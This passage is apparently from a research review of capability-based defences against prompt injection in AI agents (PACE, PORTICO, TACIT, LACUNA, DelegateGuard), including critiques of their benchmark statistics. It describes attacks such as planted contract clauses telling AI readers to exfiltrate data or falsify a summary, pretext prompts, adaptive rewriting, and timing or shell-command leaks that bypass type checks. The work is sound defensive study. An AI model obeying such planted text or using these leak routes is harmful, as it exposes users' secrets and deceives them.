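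Another tool checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with only eight rights, it found that the agent could never obtain the right to delete a customer, because the rules on prerequisites and forbidden combinations contradicted each other. Since even a policy this small contained such a mistake, larger ones probably will too.

### What zero successes can show

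If an attack really succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Suresh and Gao report 949 attacked runs on AgentDojo. For that many runs, the bound is about 0.3%, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be that high.

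But their percentages don't fit 949 runs. An attack success rate of 5.09% would require 48.3 successful attacks, and 48 and 49 give 5.06% and 5.16%. AgentDojo's first version had 629 pairs, and 32 successes out of 629 round to 5.09%. All seven non-zero AgentDojo percentages in the table's two middle columns match a whole number of runs out of 629, and only one also matches 949. Progent's 59.64% fits 949 but not 629. The most likely explanation is that AgentCap and the undefended agent were tested on the smaller set. If so, the comparison with Progent did not use the same attacks.

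The assumption that runs are independent matters much more. AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacker goals, so runs that share a task may succeed or fail together.

| What counts as one independent test | Number | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacked run, as reported | 949 | 0.3% |
| Each attacked run, if there were 629 | 629 | 0.5% |
| Each user task | 97 | 3.0% |

The runs also word the attack from the same template. If a model has learned to ignore that template, hundreds of runs count as little more than one observation and show very little about other wordings. Each condition ran only once, and GPT-5.4's settings allow its answers to vary, so a repeat could produce a different count.

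None of these bounds applies to an attacker who studies the defence before choosing the text. An attacker who knows where a gap is may be able to exploit it nearly every time, even if it appears in only one run in a thousand.

### PACE and the rights that a request implies

Vetting a tool once, at installation, can't always replace checking each call. Li and colleagues show this with an email tool whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. One version has a description with instructions to fill in a fixed template, while another has instructions to copy a password into the message. Both versions have the same code, so a code review can't distinguish them. They prove that if a review can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, a sound reviewer has to keep monitoring both.

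PACE therefore decides just before a call runs:

1. It freezes the call, so that nothing can change the arguments during the checks.
2. A path check traces where the arguments came from. If untrusted or secret data would flow into a risky action, the check looks for the cheapest way to break the connection.
3. A capability check lists the effects of the call and compares them with rights that fixed code has derived from the user's request. Text from the model or a tool can't add to those rights.
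4. If the capability check approves a call that the path check wanted to block, the call can go ahead.

The path check could remove a single argument, but it nearly always blocks the whole call, because the software usually can't determine whether the model would have made the same call without that argument. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the path check found something to remove in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%), so an agent can do very little under this rule.

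Step 4 makes the agent useful again but weakens the security guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that a stricter version of PACE keeps untrusted and secret data away from risky actions along every path it can represent. That guarantee does not hold in general for the version they tested, which allows overrides.

The evaluation of PACE used eight benchmarks and three models. On AgentDojo, PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective attack from 48.0% to 0% with Qwen-3.8-27B, from 99.84% to 5.09% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 100% to 8.11% with gpt-5.6-luna. Across the benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. The largest drop in utility was less than three points.

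Attack success rates without a defence can be surprisingly high, but they vary widely. Suresh and Gao measured 33.23% for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark, while *aiAuthZ* found that AgentDojo's stock attack never worked on two current models. Results with Progent also vary widely. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 1.0% with GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues measured 69.0% with gpt-5.6-luna. How researchers connect a model to a benchmark seems to matter almost as much as the defence, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

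Li and colleagues tested which part of PACE accounted for its results by running the same 1,167 cases with every combination of its path check, its capability check and a component that adapts how calls execute. They used only Qwen-3.8-27B.

| Benchmark and measure | No defence | Path check only | Capability check only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
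| AgentDojo, utility | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 25.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, utility | 66.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB (attacks on a personal agent), attack success | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions), refusals | 42.2% | 78.4% | 99.3% | 2.3% |

Checking calls against rights derived from the request gave most of the protection by itself. The path check also stopped attacks on AgentDojo, but mainly by stopping the agent from working. The third component added little security on most benchmarks but prevented mass refusals on MCPTox. Li and colleagues concede that the full combination showed no security benefit over smaller ones.

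On the ablation cases, PACE halved the agent's utility on AgentDyn, although the loss over the full benchmark was under three points. No attack from Agent Security Bench succeeded on these cases even without a defence, while the full tests with the same model recorded success rates of up to 88.5%. The ablation results on that benchmark therefore cannot be used to tell which part of PACE helped.

### An attacker who adapts, and the attacks left out

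Before testing an adaptive attacker, Li and colleagues checked all 629 pairs of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo to see whether the user's request already gave the agent the rights the attacker needed.

| Setting | Attacks needing rights the task lacks | Attacks within the task's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 60 | 84 |
| Slack | 39 | 66 |
| Travel | 93 | 47 |
| Workspace | 183 | 57 |
| Total | 375 | 254 |

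Withholding rights can stop the 375 attacks in the middle column. For the other 254, PACE has to rely on its other checks, such as checking where the arguments came from. Most of the banking attacks are in this second group because many banking tasks already involve moving money.

For the adaptive test, Li and colleagues picked 30 pairs from the middle column, ten each from Slack, travel and workspace. A model rewrote the attack text after seeing earlier attempts, the agent's tool calls and PACE's reasons for refusing those calls. It had up to 50 attempts at each pair. Without a defence, 21 of the 30 attacks succeeded, nine of them only after rewriting. With PACE, none succeeded in 1,500 attempts.

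In 14 of the 30 pairs, the attacker got the agent to make the harmful call, 157 times in all. PACE blocked every one, so the protection didn't depend on the model resisting. Li and colleagues give a 95% upper bound of 11.4% on the attack success rate, based on the 30 pairs rather than the 1,500 attempts, which are not independent.

The test was also easy for PACE. Every target required a right that the user's request did not supply, and the capability check refuses such calls whatever text led to them. An attacker could succeed only by finding a fault in the software or a harmful call that the software misclassified. The test left out all of banking and the 254 attacks that needed only rights the task already had, where adapting the text might have helped more. The attacker and the agent were also the same fairly small model.

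Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap only against the benchmarks' fixed attacks, and Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with fixed scenarios. Neither paper reports a test against an attacker who adapted to the defence.

### Taking a right away when a step is finished

AgentCap's tokens expire after a set time, but coding tasks have no fixed schedule. An agent may need a file for only one step. Santos-Grueiro calls a right that remains after its purpose has ended "lingering authority". PORTICO removes such rights when a trusted event shows that the step is over.

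In his main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file, `api.py`, into another, `serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with rights to `api.py` and its tests.
2. It asks for `serialization.py`. A contract written for the task allows this, so PORTICO issues labels for reading and changing that file.
3. The agent makes the change, and PORTICO runs the tests.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the labels. If the agent tries one again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

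The agent can't extend or end a right by claiming to have finished a step, because PORTICO ignores such claims. PORTICO also blocks access throughout to a file of packaging notes that the contract forbids the agent to open.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| Attempt after the step was over | Rights never withdrawn | PORTICO |
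|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | allowed in 10 of 10 | allowed in 0 of 10 |
| Writing to a file, from a fixed script | done in 6 of 6 | done in 0 of 6 |
| Changing a file, altering Git data or contacting a server, with a live model | done in 6 of 6 | done in 0 of 6 |

This shows that revocation works as designed and nothing else in the system would have stopped the late actions. The results don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old right in ordinary work, and Santos-Grueiro says the live tests are not estimates of that rate.

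In a broader test of 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, an agent with full access broke the rules in every run. With a fixed list of permitted tools and paths, it broke them in 82% of runs, and with PORTICO in none of 85. But the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scoring program counted as a violation, so this result mainly confirms that PORTICO follows its contract. The 85 runs were five repeats of each scenario, which Santos-Grueiro sensibly treats as a check on reproducibility and not as extra evidence. Treating the runs as independent would give an upper bound of 3.5% on the violation rate, while counting scenarios gives 16%.

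However, PORTICO left some work unfinished. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, it completed 161 of 185 runs, against 180 with the fixed list. A version that could never add rights to the initial set completed only 21%, so most of PORTICO's usefulness came from granting rights on request. On 14 tasks in real software projects, every setup, including the one with full access, finished all the tasks without a forbidden action. These results show that PORTICO can work with real code, but not that it makes the work safer. In further runs on such projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 cases, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew a right too early or gave the agent no way to get it back.

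PORTICO also hides unavailable rights from the model to discourage it from trying to use them. The evidence that this works is mixed. In one set of tasks, the model made 67 forbidden attempts under PORTICO and 84 when it could see every option, but in another set it made 48 under PORTICO and 39 with every option visible.

Revocation can also fail because of timing. If PORTICO approves a call and the step ends before the call takes effect, the action may go through after the right has been revoked. In the tests, PORTICO handled one request at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to check the right again immediately before each action.

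Revocation also cannot remove what the model has already read. If an agent reads a file of customer records, the contents stay in its context after the label stops working. Whether they can leak then depends on which sinks the agent can still reach.

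## Experiments with agents that must write capability-safe code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system from the Swiss university EPFL, and tests how well models work under it. TACIT keeps secrets, such as customer records, out of the model's context so that the model can't leak them. The model writes a program to process a secret, a compiler checks the program, and the program runs without showing the model the secret.

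An agent using TACIT submits short programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose language with an experimental feature for tracking capabilities. A single program may both use files and send email, which would otherwise take separate tool calls. Before any of the program runs, the compiler checks it and rejects the whole program if any part uses a right it was not given.

Checking the whole program catches leaks in which every step is individually allowed. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a private file and send text to a model in the cloud. A sandbox that permits both actions also permits sending the file to the cloud. PACE checks tool calls for protected text but misses paraphrases. TACIT attaches the restriction to the value, so rewording the text doesn't remove it.

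### Capture sets

In a typed language, the compiler tracks what kind of value each part of a program produces. A function that takes text and returns a whole number has the type `String -> Int`. Capture checking adds a capture set to the type, which lists the capabilities that the value might use. A capability is an ordinary value, such as an object that gives access to a file. If the function also writes to a file called `log`, its type becomes `String ->{log} Int`.

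A function with an empty capture set is pure. It can compute a result from its input, but it can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything.

When a program passes a function to other code, that code's type limits which capabilities the function may capture. If C is the function's capture set and A is the permitted set, the compiler accepts the function only when C ⊆ A. The compiler may count a capability that the function would never use, so it sometimes rejects harmless programs. As with the access graph, the analysis is reliable when it rules out access, in this case by showing that a function does not capture a capability.

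### The Classified wrapper

The operator marks some folders as classified. When a program reads a file in one of them, it gets the text in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The program can't take the text out and can only process it with the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps their results.

The compiler accepts this program, which measures the length of a secret key:

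```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("/project/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map { text => text.length }
}
```

It rejects this one, which differs by one added line:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("/project/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map { text =>
    println(text)
    text.length
  }
}
```

The function in the first program uses only its input, so its capture set is empty. The second function also prints, which requires a capability for input and output, so its capture set contains that capability. Because `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set, the compiler rejects the second program, whatever the model's reason for adding the line that prints. The error message goes back to the model, which can try again.

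The length in the first program is also wrapped, and it stays wrapped in later turns of the conversation. If the model prints it, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the actual number appears on the user's terminal through a separate channel. Someone at the terminal can therefore still see the secrets. TACIT protects them only from the cloud model and from whatever its program can reach.

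A program could also put a secret in an error message, so TACIT hides errors that occur inside `map`. In one version of the system, a failed program can therefore look successful to the model while the user gets a blank answer.

Pure functions alone can't do tasks such as summarising a contract, so TACIT provides a second model that has no tools and that the operator trusts to read secrets. A program can send this model a classified document and get back a classified summary. The first model plans the work and never sees the document or the summary.

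### Rights that end with their block

`requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder and makes it available only to the code between the braces. The capability is no longer valid after the closing brace.

A program might try to keep the right by returning a function such as `() => access("/project/notes.txt").read()`, which would read the file whenever it was called later. The compiler rejects this because the function's capture set includes the folder's capability, which has no meaning outside the block. Without the `() =>`, the code reads the file at once and returns its text, which is allowed because text carries no right to read anything. PORTICO withdraws an agent's rights when a step is finished, so it has to refuse late attempts while the agent runs. TACIT checks the program before it starts and rejects it if it would keep a right too long.

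Some checks still happen while the program runs. The compiler can't evaluate every file name in advance, so the library blocks any path outside the requested folder when the program tries to open it.

In the published interface, the model chooses which folder, websites or commands its program requests. lampepfl's installation guide, *TACIT*, lists settings for marking folders as classified and for blocking some commands, but none for limiting which folders or websites a program may request. An operator who wants such a limit apparently has to change the library. Without one, a deceived model could write a valid program that requests access to an attacker's website and sends ordinary project files there, though classified files would stay protected.

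The group seems to have addressed this since. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the guide in a directory of agent tools, describes ATC, a coding agent built on TACIT that denies access by default and grants rights temporarily or for one session.

### What TACIT trusts

Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model may cooperate fully with an attacker. They also distrust every program it writes and everything it reads from files, websites and tools. Their trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, TACIT's library and the second model.

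The second model must also retain nothing between requests. A program can send it an ordinary question and get an unwrapped answer, so if the model retained a classified document from an earlier request, the program could request the document's contents and receive them unwrapped. The type system can't check that the model retains nothing, so the operator has to ensure it.

Scala was not designed for hostile code, and some of its features let a program evade the checks, such as reflection, which lets a running program look up other code by name. TACIT therefore compiles the model's programs in "safe mode", a subset of Scala without such features. Library code may still use them if a programmer marks it as safe, without the compiler verifying that it is.

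Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides its intended guarantees. In March 2026, lampepfl's guide described safe mode as still under development, and the released version of TACIT enforced it by searching programs for forbidden patterns. This search works only if the list of patterns is complete, so it is a much weaker safeguard than a compiler's rules. The group planned to replace the search.

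The operator also has to switch off the agent's other tools. A coding agent that keeps its own command line can read the key there without submitting any Scala.

### The leak test

Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. An agent worked on it in classified mode, where secrets came in the wrapper, and in unclassified mode, where they were plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

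The researchers paired each of twelve legitimate tasks with ten injected texts, which made 120 trials. Some tasks had nothing to do with secrets, such as listing the endpoints in a README file, while others required working with them, such as anonymising employee reviews. Some of the injected texts were written to look like developer notes or system messages, and others contained a claim that the secrets were only test data, or Scala code for reading them.

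In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. Five prompts asked directly for secrets, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator replacing credentials in an emergency. This brought the total to 131 trials for each model in each mode.

| Model and trials | Secure, unclassified mode | Secure, classified mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected text | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious user | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
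| Claude Sonnet 4.6, total | 98.5% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected text | 117 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious user | 3 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, total | 91.6% | 100% |

The totals understate how much the wrapper helped MiniMax, which leaked secrets to eight of the 11 malicious users without it. They also make the test look larger than it was. Even without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked nothing in its 120 injection trials and MiniMax leaked secrets in only three, so most of the evidence about the wrapper's effect comes from the 11 malicious prompts.

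The type rules predict a perfect score, so the test mainly checks that TACIT implements them correctly. The attacks described in the paper try to persuade a model to read and print a secret, which the wrapper prevents. An attacker who looked for a fault in the compiler, or a way around it, would be a harder test.

The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. On the legitimate tasks, Sonnet completed 99.2% in classified mode and 83.3% in unclassified mode, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's 83.3% is partly an artefact, because it often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

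### AgentDojo in Scala

To test more general attacks, the researchers gave an agent Scala versions of the tools in AgentDojo and left AgentDojo's tasks and attacks unchanged. They compared the results with published figures for CaMeL, a defence that runs code in a restricted form of Python and tracks where the data came from as it runs.

The same group later ran the test with a second system, described in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In this system, a program can call the model wherever it needs a result. The model replies with Scala code, which the compiler checks against the surrounding program before the code runs. That code can call the model again.

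| Utility under attack | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini | LACUNA, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
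| Successful attacks, all settings | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column probably covers 949 attacked runs. Odersky and colleagues give a total of 963, including 574 in workspace, but no whole number of runs out of 574 gives their workspace rate of 52.86%. That rate does fit the 560 workspace runs that Zhao and colleagues report.

AgentDojo recorded one successful attack against TACIT. A user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, including the recommendation. AgentDojo counts this attack as successful if the answer contains the other hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since TACIT's policy lets users read public reviews. That is reasonable as a judgment about access rights, but if the attacker aimed to get the recommendation in front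 of the user, the attack worked, and no access right would have prevented it.

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's. This is generous to TACIT in the case of o4-mini, whose task completion rate was about 29 percentage points lower with TACIT than with CaMeL in workspace and 21 points lower in Slack. With Gemini, CaMeL failed almost completely at travel, so an average over the four settings would make TACIT look better than it should. The comparison also has no runs without a defence, so we can't tell how many of the attacks these models would have resisted anyway.

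The rules in this test also seem looser than in the leak test. Transactions, emails and reviews arrive in the wrapper, but `sendMoney` takes its recipient as plain text. If the account number is in a classified bill, the agent can pay it only by calling `sendMoney` inside `map`, and a pure function could not make that call. The published type of `sendMoney` lists no capability, so the compiler should accept the call. The model is also told that side effects inside `map` run immediately, and is asked to keep functions pure only "when possible".

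Most of the protection here may have come from keeping planted text away from the model that writes the programs. A second model reads the bill and returns the account number, but it has no tools, so an instruction in the bill to change the user's password has no effect. This separation would not stop a forged account number on the bill, because the second model would extract it correctly and the program would pay that account.

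### Typed programs and ordinary tool calls

A secure method is useful only if models can work with it, so Odersky and colleagues compared typed Scala with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks that contain no attacks. In τ²-bench, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In SWE-bench Lite, it is asked to fix 300 real software faults. The τ²-bench figures are averages over ten runs of each task.

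| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved, tool calls | Tasks solved, typed Scala | Programs that needed a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | 0.32% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.43% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | 7.93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | 1.57% |
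| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% | not reported |

Typed Scala did slightly better in all six τ²-bench comparisons but fixed five fewer faults on SWE-bench Lite. When the compiler rejected a program, the model usually needed only one or two more attempts. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, models wrote prices without escaping the dollar sign, which has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer return types and useful error messages.

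The τ²-bench results are weaker evidence about capabilities than they appear. The published types of the airline and retail tools list no capabilities or classified values, so the agents wrote typed programs without having to manage rights. Performance fell slightly on SWE-bench Lite, which did require agents to request access to files. The high completion rates in the leak test also suggest that models can handle the wrapper.

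LACUNA did worse on τ²-bench, with a wider set of tasks and different models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The difference is about 55 tasks, so it is hard to accept Zhao and colleagues' description of this result as "on par". In retail, the gap was 22 percentage points, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 3.2% of its code in retail but 89% in telecom.

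Rejected code does no harm, so the model's skill at Scala affects whether it finishes the task but not whether it acts safely. LACUNA gives the model's code more control over the agent than TACIT does, so typing may not be the only reason for the difference.

Checking a whole program can catch an error in a later step before any step runs, which is a practical advantage over separate tool calls. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a program subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the surrounding code needs a number. The compiler rejects the program, so the balance stays at 100. An agent making one call at a time might have changed the balance before the second step failed. The check covers only errors that the compiler can find, so a correct program still stops halfway if the bank's server goes down between two payments.

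Zhao and colleagues suspect that models struggle partly because their training data contain less Scala than Python. The training data also contain a great deal of JavaScript, which Endo, a set of components, extends with object capabilities. With Endo, a program gets only the objects it needs, and it can send messages to objects on other machines under the same rules. Endo's developers have a prototype for agents, called Familiar. JavaScript has no built-in types that record what a function captures, so although Endo can limit what a program receives, no compiler can confirm in advance that a function given a secret is pure.

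### What the types leave open

TACIT doesn't protect against covert channels such as timing. A function that runs for longer when one bit of a key is 1 is still pure, so `map` accepts it, and the model can learn the bit from how long the program takes. Odersky and colleagues mention leaking a single bit this way, but the model can repeat this for the rest of the key. A leak test that searches the agent's output for the key would not detect the leak. The operator could make such leaks harder by giving every program the same running time, but this would slow them all down.

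External commands are a wider gap, because the compiler checks only Scala. A program can request permission to run a command such as `cat`, which prints a file, and the library returns the output as ordinary text. Running `cat` on the key file could therefore return the key without a wrapper. TACIT's strict mode blocks `cat` and similar commands, but a permitted command such as `python` can run code that opens files. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and running the whole system in a sandbox.

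The trusted model can also be wrong. Suppose a user wants to know what has changed between two versions of a supplier's contract, and the new version raises the price but contains a sentence telling any AI reader to report that the price is the same. The trusted model has no tools and its answer stays in the wrapper, so the sentence can't make it send the contract anywhere, but it can make the summary false. The compiler checks that the result is text, so it accepts a false summary. The user may sign at the higher price even though no secret has leaked and no program has exceeded its rights.

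LACUNA lets the trusted model write code after reading the secret, so the processing can depend on the document's contents. The compiler requires this code to be pure as well. A hostile document could make the code compute the wrong answer but could not give it network access.

The last gap is that an action can be wrong but still permitted. Zhao and colleagues write, "Well-typed is not correct." They accept that an attacker can steer a model into misusing a right that its task needs, and they consider the successful attacks on LACUNA consistent with this. They suggest types that also restrict values, such as a number within a given range. A bank's library could use these types to reject a payment above £500, but they would not reject a thief's account number, because it has the same type as the plumber's.

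The library could instead require a `Payee` value that only the customer's verified payee list can create. Safe mode would prevent the model's program from making one up, so a program that tried to pay an account number copied from an email would not compile. The program would still have to pick a payee from the list, and it would compile even if it picked the wrong one.

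## Delegation between agents and misuse of rights that were granted

An agent whose rights were well chosen may hand part of its work to another agent. For example, a legal assistant might read a contract itself and have a cheaper model format the summary. The second agent needs some rights to do its share, and it may read the same hostile text as the first.

When one agent delegates to another, the second often gets all of the first one's rights. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three widely used frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none of them narrows a sub-agent's rights by default. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, tie each token to one server but don't narrow rights as they pass from one agent to the next.

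In a simulation by Dantuluri and Sundi with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent that shared its parent's credential could reach all of them. With rights narrowed to its subtask, it could reach 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment, and their company sells a related product, so the ratio means little. But the narrowed reach depends on the subtask and does not grow with the environment.

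Surapani and colleagues found that several recent proposals narrow rights each time one agent delegates to another. They call this an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### Grants in DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference monitor for agents that delegate. Each capability in this system refers to a grant with seven parts, written G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. The table shows the grants in the paper's main example, where an orchestrator (an agent that divides up the work) summarises a confidential contract and a second agent formats the summary. The depths in the table are illustrative.

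| Part | Meaning | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | holder | orchestrator | formatter |
| p | purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| L | labels of data it may handle | confidential contract | confidential contract |
| O | operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| S | sinks | reply to user, internal | reply to user |
| d | further handovers allowed | 1 | 0 |
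| r | revoked? | no | no |

The labels come from the software that fetches the data, such as an email connector. A trusted component called the adapter turns the user's request into the first grant.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if all six of these conditions hold:

- the agent is the capability's holder
- the action's purpose falls within p
- the operation is in O
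- every label on the data is in L
- the sink is in S
- nobody has revoked the capability or any capability it came from

Under a separate rule for delegation, a parent can create a child grant only if the child's purpose falls within the parent's, its labels, operations and sinks are subsets of the parent's, and its depth is smaller. The parent's capability must also be active and have a depth above zero. As in Gallo's scheme, rights cannot grow along a chain. Every transfer the monitor allows therefore traces back, through capabilities that are all still active, to a grant made for the user. Tran-Truong and colleagues call this the safety invariant. Suresh and Gao apply similar rules to AgentCap's delegation tokens and check every link in the chain.

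### The contract with a planted clause

Suppose someone has inserted a clause in the contract that tells any AI reader to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting. The formatter tries to obey, but DelegateGuard refuses the transfer because the formatter's only sink is the reply to the user. The formatter can still send the formatted summary to the user, so the task can finish.

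The same attacker could try two other routes, which different checks stop.

| What the deceived formatter tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Sending the covenants to the outside address | The address is not among its sinks |
| Creating a helper that may send to that address | The helper's sinks would not be a subset of the formatter's |
| Sending after the user has cancelled the task | Revoking the orchestrator's capability also revoked the formatter's |

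The last check matters because a queued worker may start after the user has cancelled the job. A plain list of permitted tools would let the worker proceed, since the tool is still on the list.

### Cancelling a right that several agents share

Revocation is harder when an agent gets its authority from more than one source. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a translator, which delegates to a printing agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, revoking all of the translator's and printing agent's authority would also interrupt the billing agent's work.

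Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define who should lose authority when someone removes a delegation e from a graph G:

reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken chain of delegations. In the example, nobody should lose authority, because the translator is still connected through the billing agent. If both agents withdraw at once, the translator and the printing agent should both lose authority. Software that evaluates each withdrawal separately would find that neither one removes anyone's authority, so it would cancel nothing.

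In replays of LangGraph workflows, Liu and colleagues selected 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another source of authority. Their rule always kept the agent active, whereas cancelling whole branches always cut it off. DelegateGuard avoids part of this problem because it revokes capabilities instead of agents. A translator working for two agents would hold two capabilities and lose only one. But if the printing agent's capability came from the lost one, the translator would have to issue the printing agent a new capability.

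When a chain of delegation crosses into another organisation, the first organisation may be unable to cancel the authority delegated there. In the same replays, cancellation confined to one organisation missed at least one party in all 880 cases where authority should have ended on the other side. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a general pattern. The more organisations are involved, the more the available controls depend on shared rules and infrastructure that none of them runs alone.

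The monitor also has to remember where each right came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of histories in which agents had the same current rights, but the same revocation required opposite decisions. In one history, an agent could export data only through its manager's grant, while in the other it also had a grant of its own. Given only a short extract of the events, four open-weight models answered both halves correctly in at most two of 16 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The low scores don't show that models reason badly about revocation, because the extracts could omit the grant that mattered. But they show why the monitor should keep the record instead of relying on a model's summary of events.

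Even a correct record doesn't solve PORTICO's timing problem. Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* with a worker whose action was already scheduled when the cancellation arrived.

| What the controller did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | accepted in 2 of 2 |
| Stopped issuing rights under the old authorisation | accepted in 1 of 1 |
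| Did that and also blocked the old authorisation at the sink | refused in 2 of 2 |

The sink was a local simulation, so these few runs illustrate the mechanism but don't test it on a real service. A mail server or bank would have to offer such a block for this to work.

Checking every token with its issuer allows prompt revocation but adds a network request to each action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) instead considers tokens that last perhaps five minutes. Agents have to keep renewing these tokens, and a revoked right may still work until its token expires.

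### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues built five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and writing customer notes. They planted instructions in three places (a tool's output, shared memory and a message from another agent) and tried the three kinds of attack from the contract example in each, for a total of 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked instances. Each instance had a benign control in which the worker made the transfer its task required.

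In tests with scripted actions, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 controls. Any correct implementation would do the same, because each attack broke one of the written rules. A run over 517,401 emails from the Enron archive also produced no errors, but the monitor does not read the emails' text, so this mainly tested scale.

The researchers then gave the attacked instances to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. Current frontier models are harder to deceive, but *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which each of 13 frontier models complied at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

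A more realistic study had 90 runs, 45 with attacks and 45 without. Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages and could revise their plan once after a refusal. In one email task, the agent retried the same outside address after a refusal, and the monitor refused again. Without DelegateGuard, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84%). With it, data leaked in nine (20%), and the agents completed all 45 benign tasks.

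All nine leaks were in code review, where the worker's task is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The study tested each workflow with three arrangements of agents and three places for the planted text, so code review had nine attacked runs. DelegateGuard therefore stopped no leaks in code review and allowed none in the other 36 runs. The 0.20 leak rate reflects the share of workflows with a public sink, so it doesn't predict the rate anywhere else.

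### Changing the first grant

In another experiment, Tran-Truong and colleagues left the monitor unchanged and introduced mistakes into the grants and labels it received. They repeated the 45 attacks and 45 controls for each mistake.

| What was wrong | Attacks carried out | Legitimate transfers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside sink | 30 | 0 |
| One extra outside sink, and labels missing | 30 | 0 |
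| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
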